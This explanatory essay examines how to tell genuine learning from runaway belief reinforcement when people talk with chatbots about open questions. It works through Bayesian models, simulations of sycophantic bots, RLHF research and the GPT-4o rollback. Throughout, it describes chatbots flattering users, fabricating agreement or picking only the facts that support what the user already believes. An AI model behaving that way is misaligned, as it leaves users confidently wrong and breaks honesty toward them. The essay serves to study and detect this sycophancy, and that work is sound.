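# Telling learning from runaway belief reinforcement in conversations with AI when the truth is unknown

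## What separates learning from reinforcement if nobody knows the truth?

People often ask a chatbot a question they have already half answered, and they often leave more confident in their answer. They may have learned something, or the chatbot may have restated their opinion in better prose and they mistook that for support. Researchers call it a delusional spiral when this keeps happening and each agreeable reply makes the person more confident in their next message. They have mostly studied spirals toward plainly false beliefs. When nobody can look up the answer, telling a spiral from learning requires a test other than accuracy.

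Suppose a woman owns an unsigned letter from the 1790s and suspects that a certain minor politician wrote it. She starts a conversation with a chatbot thinking the chances are about even, and forty messages later she is 95 percent sure. Perhaps the chatbot told her two things she hadn't known: that the politician was in the right town that spring, and that he shared the letter-writer's odd spelling of two common words. Or perhaps she supplied all the reasons herself, and the chatbot called each one perceptive and restated it at greater length. A chart of her confidence could look the same in both cases. So could her own account, since she would presumably say each time that the conversation had taught her a lot.

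Real cases can be just as hard to tell apart from the outside. In April 2026 ChatGPT produced a proof of a 60-year-old conjecture for Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced mathematical training. Expert mathematicians worked through the proof and found that it held, according to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*. Allan Brooks also came to believe, with a chatbot's encouragement, that he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery, but *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) includes him among its examples of delusion. Someone who heard only that an amateur and a chatbot had made a mathematical breakthrough could not tell which man was meant. In mathematics there are at least experts who can check, but the owner of the letter has nobody to ask.

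### How much a reply should move a belief

Bayes' rule is the standard account of how far a piece of evidence ought to change a belief. A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, from 0 to 1. The odds of the claim are the credence in it divided by the credence in its negation, so a credence of 0.75 means odds of 3 to 1. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is the probability of seeing it if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. In the odds form set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003), the rule is a single multiplication:

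new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose the woman's credence is 0.5, which is odds of 1 to 1. She asks about some feature of the letter, and she assumes that an impartial adviser would report a match with probability 3/5 if the politician wrote it and 2/5 if he did not. (Chandra and colleagues use the same numbers in their simulations.) A reported match has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, so the first one takes her odds to 1.5 to 1 and her credence to 0.6. A second, independent match takes her odds to 2.25 to 1 and her credence to about 0.69. After twelve independent matches in a row, her odds are about 130 to 1 and her credence is above 0.99.

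This reasoning is sound if the adviser is what she takes it to be. But suppose the chatbot would have reported a match whoever wrote the letter, because she had already said whom she suspected. The reply is then equally probable under both hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and twelve such replies should leave her belief unchanged. Medical tests work the same way. The likelihood ratio for a positive result is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate, so a test that comes back positive for everybody doesn't help identify who is ill. Her arithmetic is correct in both cases, but in the second she should have used a ratio of 1 instead of 1.5. She can't tell from the reply which ratio is correct, because the chatbot would write "the spelling matches" in either case.

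We can estimate how probable a given reply would be under each hypothesis without knowing who wrote the letter. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, people who disagree about how likely a claim is can still agree about how strongly it predicts the evidence.

### Sycophancy and where it comes from

Sycophancy is the most commonly suspected cause of a likelihood ratio of 1, but researchers define it in different ways. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) lists studies that measure it as deviation from the truth, as mirroring of a user's political stance, and as excessive affirmation in personal matters. A definition that refers to the truth can't be applied to an open question, so the word is used more broadly here to mean an adviser's tendency to agree with or validate the user's stated opinion regardless of the evidence.

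But agreement can be reasonable. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) points out that a user's opinion is itself evidence, so a rational adviser should sometimes shift toward it. If the woman has spent years reading the politician's letters, her hunch should count for something, but the adviser makes a mistake if it gives the hunch more weight than it deserves.

Chatbots seem to do this largely because of how companies train them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of replies, a reward model learns to predict which reply they will prefer, and further training pushes the chatbot toward replies with high predicted scores. If these people prefer agreement, the chatbot learns to agree. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, tested for this bias using factual questions accompanied by a user's mistaken view. For each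 question, they generated 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. The endorsing replies got the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts. When the researchers had a chatbot generate several replies and kept only the one with the best score, agreement became more common on those prompts and less common on the rest. So training on approval pushes chatbots toward agreement on only some prompts, but often enough to matter.

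In their mathematical analysis, let p be the probability that the chatbot agrees with the user before this training. Training changes that probability by p(1 − p) times the amount by which the reward favours agreement, up to a normalising factor. (The formula uses exponentiated rewards, so a few replies with very high scores can count for a lot.) If the chatbot already has a settled answer and agrees with a mistaken user only 2 percent of the time, p(1 − p) is about 0.02. If it is equally likely to agree or disagree, p(1 − p) is 0.25, more than twelve times as large. Chatbots are presumably closest to even odds on questions without a known answer, so this training would shift agreement on those questions among the most. That is an extrapolation, since the experiments used only questions with known answers.

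OpenAI ran into the problem with GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT. It released an update on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become noticeably more eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the company's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the signal that limited sycophancy. The warning signs were hard to see in advance because users in small-scale tests had liked the update.

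Approval probably doesn't fully explain why chatbots defer to users, though. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, told chatbots either that the user would see their answer or that only a private grader would. The user's false claim skewed the answers by a similar amount in both conditions. The researchers interpret deference to users as one case of a general and mostly useful habit of revising answers in light of whatever the conversation contains. Suppressing that habit has a drawback, because a model that rarely revises its answers will ignore a user's good evidence along with the bad. In their comparison of two models, Claude Opus 5 adopted a suggestion 21 percent of the time when it came from a user and 27 percent when it came from a credible source, against 78 and 98 percent for Claude Sonnet 5.

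### Why falsity cannot be the test

Chandra and colleagues define a delusional spiral as a conversation in which the user's credence in a false claim keeps rising. They call it catastrophic if that credence reaches a set threshold, 99 percent in their simulations. This definition works well in a simulation, where the modellers decide what is true. But the same agreeable chatbot drove some of their simulated users to near-certainty in the falsehood and others to near-certainty in the truth, and only the first group meets the definition. Both groups went through the same process, so it seems wrong to say that the second group learned the truth just because they happened to end up right.

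Psychiatry has a similar problem defining delusions. The glossary of the standard American handbook, the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*, defines a delusion as a false belief. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Delusion* (2009) notes that a person can have the delusion that their spouse is unfaithful and be right. It also notes that the main text of the handbook's fifth edition drops falsity and describes delusions as fixed beliefs that do not yield to conflicting evidence. That definition is better but hard to apply here, because an open question may have little conflicting evidence, and an agreeable chatbot is unlikely to volunteer what there is. In *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, Nielsen and Osler (2026) call it superficial to treat delusions simply as false beliefs, because doing so misses how a person's whole experience of reality has changed. They are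 also wary of the label "AI psychosis" because it lumps together conditions that psychiatrists keep apart. A spiral, as used here, is a fault in how someone's confidence grew, and it implies no diagnosis.

Harm doesn't work as a substitute either. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected the conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm and excluded logs without signs of delusion. This is a sensible way to find severe cases, but a person can be badly hurt by learning something true, and the letter's owner could spiral to certainty without being harmed.

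Being unable to check accuracy matters less than one might expect, because whether a single change of mind is justified depends on the support available at the time. Accuracy was never quite the right standard, since credible evidence can point to the wrong answer and an unsupported assertion can turn out to be true. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad make this point about chatbots, and it also applies to people.

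### Unknown, not yet known, or not there to be known

How much is missing depends on the question. The letter had an author, so there is a truth about who wrote it, even if no surviving record could reveal it.

Forecasts are different because the answer eventually becomes known. Someone who talks themselves into believing that their new restaurant will last two years will find out whether it does, though too late to help them decide whether to sign the lease. Researchers can therefore compute a measure that makes no use of the truth, wait for the outcomes, and check whether the measure picked out the bad reasoning. *Martingale Score* (2025) does this for language models by measuring how far changes in a model's credence can be predicted from its starting credence alone. On forecasting questions, more predictable changes went with lower accuracy, and the paper proposes the score as a stand-in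 for settings where the truth is unavailable or still unfolding.

Some questions of value may have no true answer. For example, it is not obvious that there is a correct answer to whether it would be wrong to move an ageing parent into a care home against her wishes, and philosophers disagree about whether there is. Carini's *Most Philosophers Believe in Objective Morality* quotes figures from PhilPapers' *Survey Results* for 2020, in which 62 percent of professional philosophers accepted or leaned toward moral realism, roughly the view that there are objective moral truths, and 26 percent rejected it or leaned toward rejecting it.

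Atwell and colleagues designed their method to cover moral judgments as well as forecasts. They test whether a language model's final credence follows by Bayes' rule from its own earlier credence and stated likelihoods, which they can do even if no right answer exists. But this test is too weak for the human user. The woman who multiplies her odds by 1.5 after every empty reply would pass it, because her updates are consistent with her mistaken belief about her adviser.

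### The working distinction

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) distinguishes learning from reinforcement by where the data come from. Suppose a user sees some initial evidence, forms a hypothesis and tells the chatbot about it. An honest adviser would draw its next example from the process actually at work in the world, while a sycophantic one chooses an example that the user's hypothesis would predict. A user who treats the sycophantic example as new evidence about the world will grow more confident without getting any closer to the truth.

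A user learns when the replies carry information about the world that the user lacked. A spiral requires both that the replies repeat the user's own opinion and that the user counts the repetition as new evidence. Someone who recognises an echo and gives it a likelihood ratio of 1 is not harmed by it. "Information" has to include arguments as well as facts, or it would exclude Price's proof and a consideration about the care home that a worried daughter had overlooked.

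The distinction is about what a reply depends on, not whether its sentences are true. A chatbot could tell the letter's owner only accurate things and still mislead her by mentioning the spellings that match and leaving out those that do not. Most real conversations presumably mix new information with echo, so the practical question is usually how much of a rise in confidence comes from each.

The difference can show up in four places. The first is the belief path, the record of the user's credence over time, since a person who is learning should not be able to predict which way the next reply will move them. The second is the adviser's replies, where the test is whether the chatbot would have found the spelling just as telling if the woman had named a different politician. The third is the sources behind the replies, because five reports of a match are little more evidence than one if they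 all go back to the same biography. The fourth is checks outside the conversation, by people or records that her opinion has not influenced. For example, she could show the letter to an archivist without saying whom she suspects. Price had a similar advantage. He told Scientific American that he had not known what the problem was when he pasted it in, so the chatbot had no opinion of his to echo.

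## How can an agreeable chatbot make a rational person certain of a falsehood?

If the chatbot was only echoing her, the letter owner's only mistake was to multiply her odds by 1.5 after replies that should have left them unchanged. A simulation by Chandra and colleagues shows how far this mistake can mislead someone who otherwise reasons perfectly. Their example is a person who wonders whether vaccines are safe, but the model fits the letter just as well. Suppose the politician did not write it, so that her growing confidence that he did is confidence in a falsehood.

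### One round of conversation

Each simulated conversation repeats four steps.

1. The user states an opinion. She picks a side at random in proportion to her credence, so if she is 70 percent sure that the politician wrote the letter, there is a 70 percent chance that she says he did.
2. The bot privately looks at two facts. Here they could be two features of the spelling, each of which matches the politician's with the same probabilities as before (3/5 if he wrote the letter, 2/5 if he did not). The bot does not know who wrote it.
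3. The bot reports on one of the two. With probability 1 − π it is impartial, which means that it picks a fact at random and reports it truthfully. With probability π, the sycophancy rate, it gives whichever reply will most raise her confidence in the opinion she has just stated.
4. The user updates her credence by Bayes' rule, using her own assumptions about how the bot chooses its replies.

The bot responds only to her latest opinion, with no plan to convince her of anything. If she changes her mind in the next round, it will back her new opinion.

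Chandra and colleagues started every user at a credence of 0.5 and ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of eleven sycophancy rates from 0 to 1. They counted a spiral as catastrophic even if the user later fell back below 99 percent confidence. They chose these numbers arbitrarily and report that the overall pattern does not depend much on them.

They then varied the type of bot and the type of user. A fabricating bot can invent a fact to agree with the user, while a factual bot can only choose which true fact to mention. A naive user assumes that the bot is always impartial, while an informed user knows that it may be sycophantic and tries to work out how often.

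| User | Bot | Rate of catastrophic spirals as π rises from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Fabricating | Climbs from under 1 percent to 50 percent |
| Naive | Factual | Climbs more slowly, but is already above the impartial baseline at π = 0.1 |
| Informed | Fabricating | Above the baseline from π = 0.1 to 0.5, then declines; under 2 percent throughout |
| Informed | Factual | Above the baseline from π = 0.2 and still rising after that; under 2 percent throughout |

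### A trusting user and a bot that invents facts

Each match multiplies the naive user's odds that the politician wrote the letter by 1.5, and each mismatch divides them by 1.5. She reaches 99 percent confidence once she has heard twelve more matches than mismatches. An impartial bot reports a mismatch 60 percent of the time, so the chance that she ever gets twelve matches ahead is (2/3)¹², or about 0.8 percent.

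At π = 1, the replies have no connection with the letter. The bot agrees with whatever the user has just said, and what she says depends only on her credence. She is equally likely to express either opinion first. If she says that the politician wrote the letter, the reply raises her credence, which makes her more likely to say so again. Nearly every user becomes almost certain of one answer or the other. Nothing in the process favours the truth, so for half of them that answer is false.

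Chandra and colleagues are roughly right that the opinion a user first expresses determines which way she goes, but the outcome isn't fixed quite so early. If we model her credence as a random walk, she ends up on the side she first expressed about 74 percent of the time. Once one side is three replies ahead, her credence in it is only 0.77, but she ends up on that side about 97 percent of the time. She would still call herself fairly unsure then, and the remaining ninety-odd rounds would seem to her like a steady accumulation of evidence.

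To separate the effect of agreeableness from that of fabrication, the researchers simulated a bot that fabricates facts at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It also caused spirals, but fewer than the sycophantic bot at every sycophancy rate above zero. At π = 1, its replies amount to coin tosses, which would make about 23 percent of users certain of a falsehood within 100 rounds, compared with half for the sycophantic bot. Random errors can badly mislead a user, but they don't become more likely to continue once she starts to believe them.

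Real chatbots' rate of sycophancy on this scale is uncertain. Chandra and colleagues give only an order-of-magnitude estimate, citing a 2025 evaluation by Fanous and colleagues that put the rate at 50 to 70 percent across a range of leading models.

### Why selected truths are enough

In this model, a chatbot that never states a falsehood can still lead a careful reasoner to believe one, because it sees two facts and chooses which one to mention.

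Suppose the woman says, wrongly, that the politician wrote the letter. Each feature has a 40 percent chance of matching by coincidence, so an impartial bot would report a match 40 percent of the time. A factual sycophant can report a match whenever at least one of the two features matches, which has a 1 − 0.6², or 64 percent, chance of happening. If the politician had written the letter, an impartial bot would have reported a match 60 percent of the time. So she hears slightly more support for her false theory from the factual sycophant than she would have heard for a true theory from an impartial bot.

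This bot can still support the truth more often than the falsehood. If she says that the politician did not write the letter, it can find a supporting fact 84 percent of the time, and when both facts go against her opinion, it has to report one of them. Spirals are therefore less common than with the fabricating bot. In the random walk, a naive user who can talk indefinitely with a fully sycophantic factual bot has about a 15 percent chance of ever reaching false certainty.

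That advantage depends heavily on the bot having few facts to choose from, and the researchers chose two per round for convenience. With five facts per round, the bot could support the false theory 92 percent of the time, and with ten, more than 99 percent. A real chatbot discussing a real archive has far more than ten facts available, so in practice a ban on fabrication might achieve much less than the simulation suggests.

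### A user who suspects flattery

The informed user knows exactly how both kinds of reply work. She is unsure only about the sycophancy rate, and starts by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After each reply, she revises her beliefs about the letter and the bot together. If the bot agrees both when she says the politician wrote the letter and when she says he didn't, she becomes more suspicious of it and gives its later replies less weight.

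On average this works well. The users' estimates of π tended toward the true value, and users who faced a highly sycophantic bot mostly stayed near a credence of 0.5, which is the right credence when their only source provides no information.

The fabricating bot misled these users most often at middling sycophancy rates. At low rates, it rarely echoes the user, so it has few chances to mislead her. At high rates, its replies follow her opinions so closely that she soon notices and disregards them. In between, the bot gives enough honest replies to earn some trust, and an unlucky user can then mistake a run of echoes for honest reports. At very high rates, a bot that fabricated at random misled users more often than the sycophantic one, because its replies don't correlate with what the user says and so are harder to detect as false.

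The factual bot is harder to detect. A bot that always fabricates agreement never contradicts her, so a long run without contradiction reveals it. But a factual bot, even at π = 1, contradicts her whenever both facts go against her, which happens 16 percent of the time when her opinion is true and 36 percent when it is false. Chandra and colleagues suggest that this is why informed users did worse against the factual bot than against the fabricating one. Another reason is probably that the factual bot's replies always carry some information about the letter, so a rational user should never ignore them completely, and a run of weak evidence can mislead her by chance.

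### How ideal is the ideal Bayesian?

Public accounts of this work have tended to treat the two kinds of user as one. The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove* describes the four conditions accurately, but its headline does not distinguish between them and calls simulations a proof. UNU's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes the simulated user as an agent who should by definition be immune to manipulation. The paper's own title encourages this reading by including the phrase "even in ideal Bayesians".

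The user who spirals half the time is ideal in a narrow sense. She applies Bayes' rule without error, but she is so certain the bot is impartial that no evidence can change her mind. An impartial adviser would contradict her about 40 percent of the time even if she were right, yet she can go through fifty rounds without a contradiction and still not doubt the bot's impartiality. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* also assumes that its user never doubts this.

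Economists call such a person a misspecified Bayesian, someone who updates by Bayes' rule on a possibly mistaken model of where her evidence comes from. According to *Misspecified Bayesianism*, this requirement rules out almost nothing when there are finitely many possibilities and the person starts by giving each of them some credence. Almost any pattern of beliefs about who wrote the letter could come from flawless updating on some wrong model. So we learn little from the fact that a Bayesian can spiral unless we also know that her model of the adviser was reasonable.

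Chandra and colleagues argue that their simulated users set an upper limit on how well real people could resist sycophancy. This doesn't hold for the naive simulated user, because a real person who is bad at arithmetic but recognizes flattery could easily do better.

There is some evidence that people allow for a chatbot's tendency to agree with them. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had 1,510 American adults make decisions such as how much to invest or give away. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot. About 62 percent of the considerations the chatbot raised favoured the participant's side. Yet the chats brought people who had leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations compared with people who had no chat. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82 percent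 had expected the chats to drive people apart. Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that people who expect flattery allow for it and still pick up the useful information. Consistent with this, participants who used AI at least weekly converged more than the rest. The chats lasted only about three minutes, so the experiment provides little evidence about someone forty days into a conversation.

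### A limit of one in 99

The argument below uses a theorem about betting to show how badly a Bayesian with the right model can do. It is not one of Chandra and colleagues' results.

Let O be the woman's odds that the politician wrote the letter, when in fact he did not. She begins at 50-50, so O starts at 1. Each reply multiplies O by its likelihood ratio,

probability of this reply if he wrote it ÷ probability of this reply if he did not

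where both probabilities take into account the conversation so far and average over whatever she still doesn't know about π. To find the multiplier she should get on average, weight each possible reply by how probable it really is. He didn't write the letter, so those weights are the probabilities on the bottom of the fraction, and they cancel. What remains is the sum of the probabilities of all the possible replies if he had written it, and that sum is 1. So on average her odds on the falsehood do not rise, whatever strategy the bot follows. Her own stated opinions make no difference, because she draws them from her credence and they carry no further information about the letter. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) contains the same proof for posterior odds in a different setting.

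A quantity that can't fall below zero, and that doesn't rise on average, can't often become very large. Credence of 99 percent means odds of 99 to 1. Suppose she had a 1 in 50 chance of getting there, and stopped the conversation when she did. Those cases alone would contribute 99/50, or almost 2, to an average that has to be 1. The exact limit comes from an inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939, reviewed in *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022):

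chance of ever reaching 99 percent confidence in the falsehood ≤ 1/99

This is about 1 percent, and it applies however long she talks to the bot.

The impartial bot's chance of (2/3)¹², or about 1 in 130, is within the limit of 1 in 99. It is a little below the limit because her odds change by a factor of 1.5 at each step, so they overshoot 99 by jumping from about 86 to about 130. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) attributes this kind of gap between the actual probability and Ville's limit to the same overshooting.

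The limit applies to the chance averaged over her prior on the sycophancy rate, so the chance at one particular rate can be higher if it is lower at others. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026) includes the same warning about a similar bound in product testing. If she had divided her prior equally among the eleven simulated rates, the limit for any single rate would be 11/99, or 1 in 9. The limit also depends on her starting credence. Someone who begins with a credence of 0.8 in the falsehood has starting odds of 4, and her limit is 4/99.

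The simulation results are consistent with this. The informed users' spiral rates are all under 2 percent, and some are above the baseline, so Chandra and colleagues are technically right that sycophancy can harm even a user who knows how the bot works. But the 50 percent figure is about fifty times the limit, and almost all of that risk comes from the naive user's mistaken trust in the bot.

They reply that small rates matter at scale, and quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who said that 0.1 percent of a billion users is still a million people. This is fair, but an honest adviser also produces some false certainty, so only the cases beyond that number can be attributed to sycophancy.

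The limit is also relevant to the cases that motivated the model. Eugene Torres, an accountant, came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe. Both he and Allan Brooks eventually suspected their chatbots of sycophancy but continued to spiral. The informed user is meant to show that such a person need not be reasoning badly. But if Torres had started with a credence of 1 in 1,000 that he was trapped in a false universe, and had a correct model of the chatbot, his chance of ever reaching 99 percent would have been at most about 1 in 99,000. It is much more likely that he suspected flattery but didn't discount it enough.

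### What a persuader can do to someone who knows the game

Chandra and colleagues compare their informed user to the judge in an economic model from Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011). A prosecutor chooses how to investigate a defendant and must report the result honestly. The judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation. In the paper's example, 30 percent of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and 3/7 of the innocent ones. An incriminating result then means a 50 percent chance of guilt, so the judge convicts. She convicts 60 percent of defendants even though she knows that only 30 percent are guilty.

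Knowing the prosecutor's full strategy still gives the judge some protection, because the prosecutor is subject to the same limit as the chatbot. The odds of guilt start at 3/7 and must reach 1 for her to convict, so the chance of convicting an innocent defendant can be at most 3/7, which is what the prosecutor achieves. The limit is this high because the judge will convict at 50 percent confidence. If she required 99 percent, it would fall to 3/7 divided by 99, or about 1 in 230.

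A skilled persuader can often give someone with the right model a mild false belief, but only rarely a near-certain one. If the person starts at even odds, the chance of reaching 75 percent confidence in a falsehood is at most 1 in 3, and the chance of reaching 95 percent is at most 1 in 19. The owner of the letter might reasonably worry about the first risk even if she understands her chatbot perfectly, particularly if 75 percent confidence is enough for her to auction the letter under the politician's name.

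### Thresholds and tipping points

In Chandra and colleagues' simulations, the danger to a naive user grows steadily with the sycophancy rate. Other researchers have proposed that there is a threshold, below which a person's belief settles down by itself and above which it runs away. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, borrow their model from the physics of feedback. They track H, the logarithm of the user's odds on the delusional view, which is 0 when the user is undecided. In the simplest version H changes at the rate

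aH − 2r sinh H

The first term is the feedback. Its strength, a, is how much the chatbot echoes the user multiplied by how much the user enjoys flattery. The second term moves the user back toward being undecided, and r sets its strength. (Sinh(H) is close to H when H is small and grows much faster than H when H is large.) For small H, the expression is roughly (a − 2r)H, so a slight lean fades if a is less than 2r. If a is more than 2r, the lean grows until the second term balances the first, and the belief settles on one side or the other. Physicists call this symmetry breaking, because the belief can't stay in the middle even though the setup favours neither side.

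Crossing the threshold doesn't by itself produce certainty. With r = 0.5 the threshold is a = 1, and at a = 1.5 the belief settles at a credence of about 0.83. Holding someone at 99 percent would take feedback almost eleven times the threshold. The model also relies on the questionable assumption that users drift back toward indecision without feedback, whereas a Bayesian who has counted a piece of evidence keeps it.

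Chandra and colleagues' model also has a threshold, which doesn't depend on that assumption. A naive user who is already almost certain that the politician wrote the letter will nearly always say so, and a fabricating bot will then report a match with probability π + 0.4(1 − π). If π is above 1/6, this probability is more than half, so on average the replies strengthen her belief. Below 1/6, they tend to weaken it. For the factual bot, the threshold is 5/12. The simulated spiral rate doesn't jump suddenly at these points, presumably because the researchers counted anyone who reached 99 percent even briefly. The threshold would be visible in a measure of whether people recover.

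These models predict a pattern that an observer could look for without knowing the truth. Above the threshold, repeated conversations that start near indecision should end in two clusters, with few in the middle, and a tiny initial lean should decide which cluster each one joins. Ghosh and colleagues propose testing a chatbot by starting several fresh conversations from a state of confusion, leaning slightly one way or the other, and seeing whether it supplies conflicting evidence. An honest adviser with the same facts should mostly lead in the same direction each time. Another sign is that a belief formed above the threshold may persist after the feedback weakens, an effect called hysteresis.

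So far these signs have appeared mainly in machines. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) reports both in populations of chatbots that influence one another. In a narrow transition zone, the populations ended up either mostly believing a claim or mostly rejecting it. With one model, Mistral, hysteresis was absent for plausible claims and strongest for implausible ones, which the chatbots were slow to accept but then held on to. People may not behave like these chatbots.

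In *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026), Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti extend their model to a society in which people influence their neighbours as well as talking to chatbots. They describe how a few well-connected "teachers" who steadily move toward the truth can bring everyone else out of a shared delusion, and derive a formula for how long this takes. They tested this only on simulated networks. The method also needs teachers who can find out the truth, so it cannot help the owner of the letter.

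For people, there is evidence of feedback but not yet of a threshold. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) analysed chat logs from 19 people who had experienced delusions. A model in which user and chatbot influence each other fitted the logs much better than one in which the chatbot does not influence the user. In their model, the effect of each delusional message fades, and effects accumulate only if the next message arrives before the last has worn off. That resembles a threshold, but they did not test for one, and their sample includes nobody whose beliefs settled down. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) suggests using methods from the same branch of mathematics to look for turning points in long chat records, but does not do so.

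Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment is the closest to a direct test because it varied how sycophantic the chatbot was. The more sycophantic version brought opposite-leaning people together less than the ordinary one did, but it didn't drive them measurably further apart than having no chat. There may be no threshold, or three minutes with either version may fall well short of it. Distinguishing between these possibilities would require testing many more levels of sycophancy and much longer conversations.

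## What pattern should a learner's beliefs follow over time?

The clusters and tipping points in these models would be visible only across many conversations, and they depend on the details of each model. Probability theory provides a more general standard that applies to every step of any conversation, and checking it requires only a record of people's credences.

### Why a learner can't predict her next change of mind

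If the letter's owner expected the next reply to make her more confident, she would already have a reason to be more confident now. So a consistent Bayesian expects her credence after the next reply to equal her credence before it. This is the martingale property. She may still expect a large change, as long as the possible rises and falls cancel out once she weights them by their probabilities. (The philosopher Kevin Dorst argues that predictable changes of mind can be rational, a claim that *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization* disputes.)

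To prove this, we multiply her probability of getting each possible reply by the credence she would have after getting it. By Bayes' rule, each product is her probability that she gets that reply and the politician wrote the letter. The products add up to her probability that he wrote it, which is her present credence.

Suppose her credence is 0.6, and she trusts the chatbot to report a match with probability 0.6 if he wrote the letter and 0.4 if he didn't. By her own forecast, the chance of a match is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.52. A match would take her to 0.692 and a mismatch would take her to 0.5. The average is

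0.52 × 0.692 + 0.48 × 0.5 = 0.6

Now suppose that the chatbot is the fully sycophantic, fabricating bot from Chandra and colleagues' simulation. She says that the politician wrote the letter 60 percent of the time, and hears of a match. The other 40 percent of the time she says that he didn't, and hears of a mismatch. Her average credence becomes

0.6 × 0.692 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.615

She still expects her credence to stay at 0.6, because she thinks the bot is impartial. But an observer who knew the bot was sycophantic could predict the rise. If she had started at 0.4, the same bot would have lowered her average credence by the same amount, to 0.385. Her belief tends to move further toward whichever side she already favours. This drift is proportional to the sycophancy rate, so a bot that flatters her half the time produces half as much drift as one that always does.

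An honest adviser can produce the same rise. If the politician did write the letter, an impartial bot reports a match 60 percent of the time, as often as the sycophant does at this credence, so her average credence again rises to 0.615. Learning should work this way, since honest evidence tends to move people toward the truth. The martingale property holds only when we average over both the cases where she is right and those where she is wrong.

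Suppose she investigates 100 letters, starts with a credence of 0.6 about each, and is right about 60 of them. An impartial adviser raises her average credence to 0.615 on those 60 and lowers it to 0.577 on the other 40, which leaves the overall average at 0.6. The sycophant raises it to 0.615 on both groups, so the overall average also rises to 0.615. An observer can detect that rise without knowing which letters she is right about, but has to look at many letters.

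### How much should beliefs move?

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) derives a second test from the martingale property. It defines movement as the sum of the squared changes in a person's credence, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), where p is the credence. Uncertainty is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and zero when the person is certain either way. The paper shows that a Bayesian's expected movement equals her expected reduction in uncertainty, whatever kind of evidence she receives. People who keep changing their minds should therefore be getting more certain, and they should not become very certain without changing their minds a fair amount.

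To see why, suppose a reply takes someone's credence from p to q. The movement minus the reduction in uncertainty is

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

She knows p before the reply arrives, so the first factor on the right is fixed. The martingale property implies that p − q averages zero, so the whole expression also averages zero.

In the letter example, her uncertainty starts at 0.24. A match moves her credence by 0.092, which is 0.0085 when squared, and reduces her uncertainty to 0.213. A mismatch moves it by 0.1, which is 0.01 when squared, and increases her uncertainty to 0.25. A match has probability 0.52 and a mismatch 0.48, so the average squared movement and the average reduction in uncertainty are both 0.0092.

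The table repeats this calculation for other bots in the simulation. In each case, the user starts at 0.6 and believes the bot is impartial, whether or not it is. The averages are over many claims, 60 percent of them true.

| Bot | Average credence after one reply | Average movement | Average reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 0.600 | 0.0092 | 0.0092 |
| Fully sycophantic, fabricating | 0.615 | 0.0091 | 0.0122 |
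| Fully sycophantic, factual | 0.609 | 0.0092 | 0.0110 |
| Fabricating at random | 0.596 | 0.0093 | 0.0085 |

With either sycophantic bot, the user gains more certainty than the changes in her beliefs justify. The factual sycophant never reports anything false, but it still produces 60 percent as much drift as the fabricating one. The bot that fabricates at random has the opposite effect, because its replies pull her back toward 0.5 and she changes her mind too much for the certainty she gains. Both kinds of fabricating bot made simulated users certain of falsehoods, but the direction of this mismatch helps to distinguish an adviser that echoes the user from one that is merely unreliable.

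The gap is much larger over a whole conversation. A learner who starts at 0.5 and continues until she is certain should accumulate 0.25 of movement on average. If we again model the naive user's credence as a random walk, the fully sycophantic, fabricating bot takes the user to near-certainty with about 0.07 of movement on average. A learner usually has more setbacks on the way, such as a good argument against her theory, which she later answers.

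Augenblick and Rabin also work out how common reasoning errors affect the balance, assuming the evidence is honest. Overreacting to new evidence and neglecting what one already knew both produce too much movement. Underreacting produces too little, as does confirmation bias, which they model as giving too much weight to one's existing belief.

This makes the naive user's result easy to misread. She overreacts by treating worthless replies as evidence, yet her beliefs show too little movement because the replies follow her opinion. An observer who sees only her credences could mistake her for someone with confirmation bias and an honest adviser. The test can provide evidence that something is reinforcing her belief, but it can't be used to determine whether the cause is the chatbot or her own reasoning.

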